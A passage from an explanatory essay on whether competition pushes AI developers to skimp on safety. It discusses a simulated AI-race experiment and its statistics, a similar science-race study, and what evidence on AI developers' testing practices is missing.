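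The voluntary pause also left the matter unresolved. After several accidents at government laboratories, the US government paused funding from October 2014 to December 2017 for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It could maintain this pause because it controlled the funding, but it has no such control over AI companies that get their money from investors and customers.

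### An AI race in the laboratory

Real AI races are too few and too secret for a controlled comparison, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a simulated race in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

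Players who won or tied risked a setback, and this risk rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a player who chose unsafe development half the time faced a 30 percent risk. The risk fell only on the player who made the unsafe choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but players chose unsafe development about as often when it was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. The researchers also measured players' general appetite for risk, which didn't predict their choices.

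The other player's behaviour mattered more. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one were 84 to 90 percent higher, depending on the statistical model. This was the most reliable result, and it resembles the retaliation in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent in one model (*p* = 0.048) and 27 percent in another (*p* = 0.113). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the first result is, barely.

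The effect also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen unsafe development when their opponent hadn't. For them, the estimates imply that being one step *ahead* raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 20 percent. Perhaps some players who gained a lead by taking risks saw no reason to stop. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these patterns.

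Tiokhin and Derex ran a similar experiment about science in 2019. Their players could gather more evidence before guessing an answer, and those who competed to answer first gathered less and made more mistakes. People therefore seem to hurry in both kinds of race in experimental games.

Careless players in the AI experiment harmed only themselves, so it can't show how a company will treat strangers. If anything, it is a reason to be wary of relying on the share of the risk that a developer bears, because many players still chose unsafe development when their own risk could rise to 90 percent.

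### What is missing from the AI record

Structural biologists report resolution, a number that outsiders can use to compare thousands of structures. AI developers have no equivalent measure of how careful they have been. They publish test results, but they choose many of the tests, and a good result can mean either that the model is safe or that the testers didn't look hard enough for problems. The length of testing is a poor measure of effort, because ten people with good tools may find more in a week than two people find in three months.

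OpenAI says that automation made its tests faster, but outsiders can't easily check whether the tests are also worse. Testers could find out by running the older, slower tests on a few finished models as well. If they kept finding serious problems that the faster tests had missed, OpenAI would have been sacrificing safety to save time. If they found nothing new over several models, OpenAI's explanation would be much more credible.

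The AI record also has no comparison group like the structural genomics teams. Nobody trains models at frontier scale without competing for customers, investors or a technological lead. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI had fewer close rivals when it tested GPT-4 than when it tested o3, but it also had less experience and poorer tools then, so the shorter tests of o3 can't be attributed to competition alone.

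Public information about the companies is also lopsided. Companies announce their pauses, while news of their shortcuts usually comes from employees who talk to reporters. Liu reported that some people suspected safety was becoming an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell a pause made for safety from one made because a training run had gone badly.

Evaluators working inside the companies could record when each test was due to finish, whether it did, and what the company knew about its rivals when it decided to release the model. With data from enough releases, they could check whether developers skip more tests when a rival is about to launch. That would be the closest equivalent yet to Hill and Stein's comparison of crowded and uncrowded proteins.
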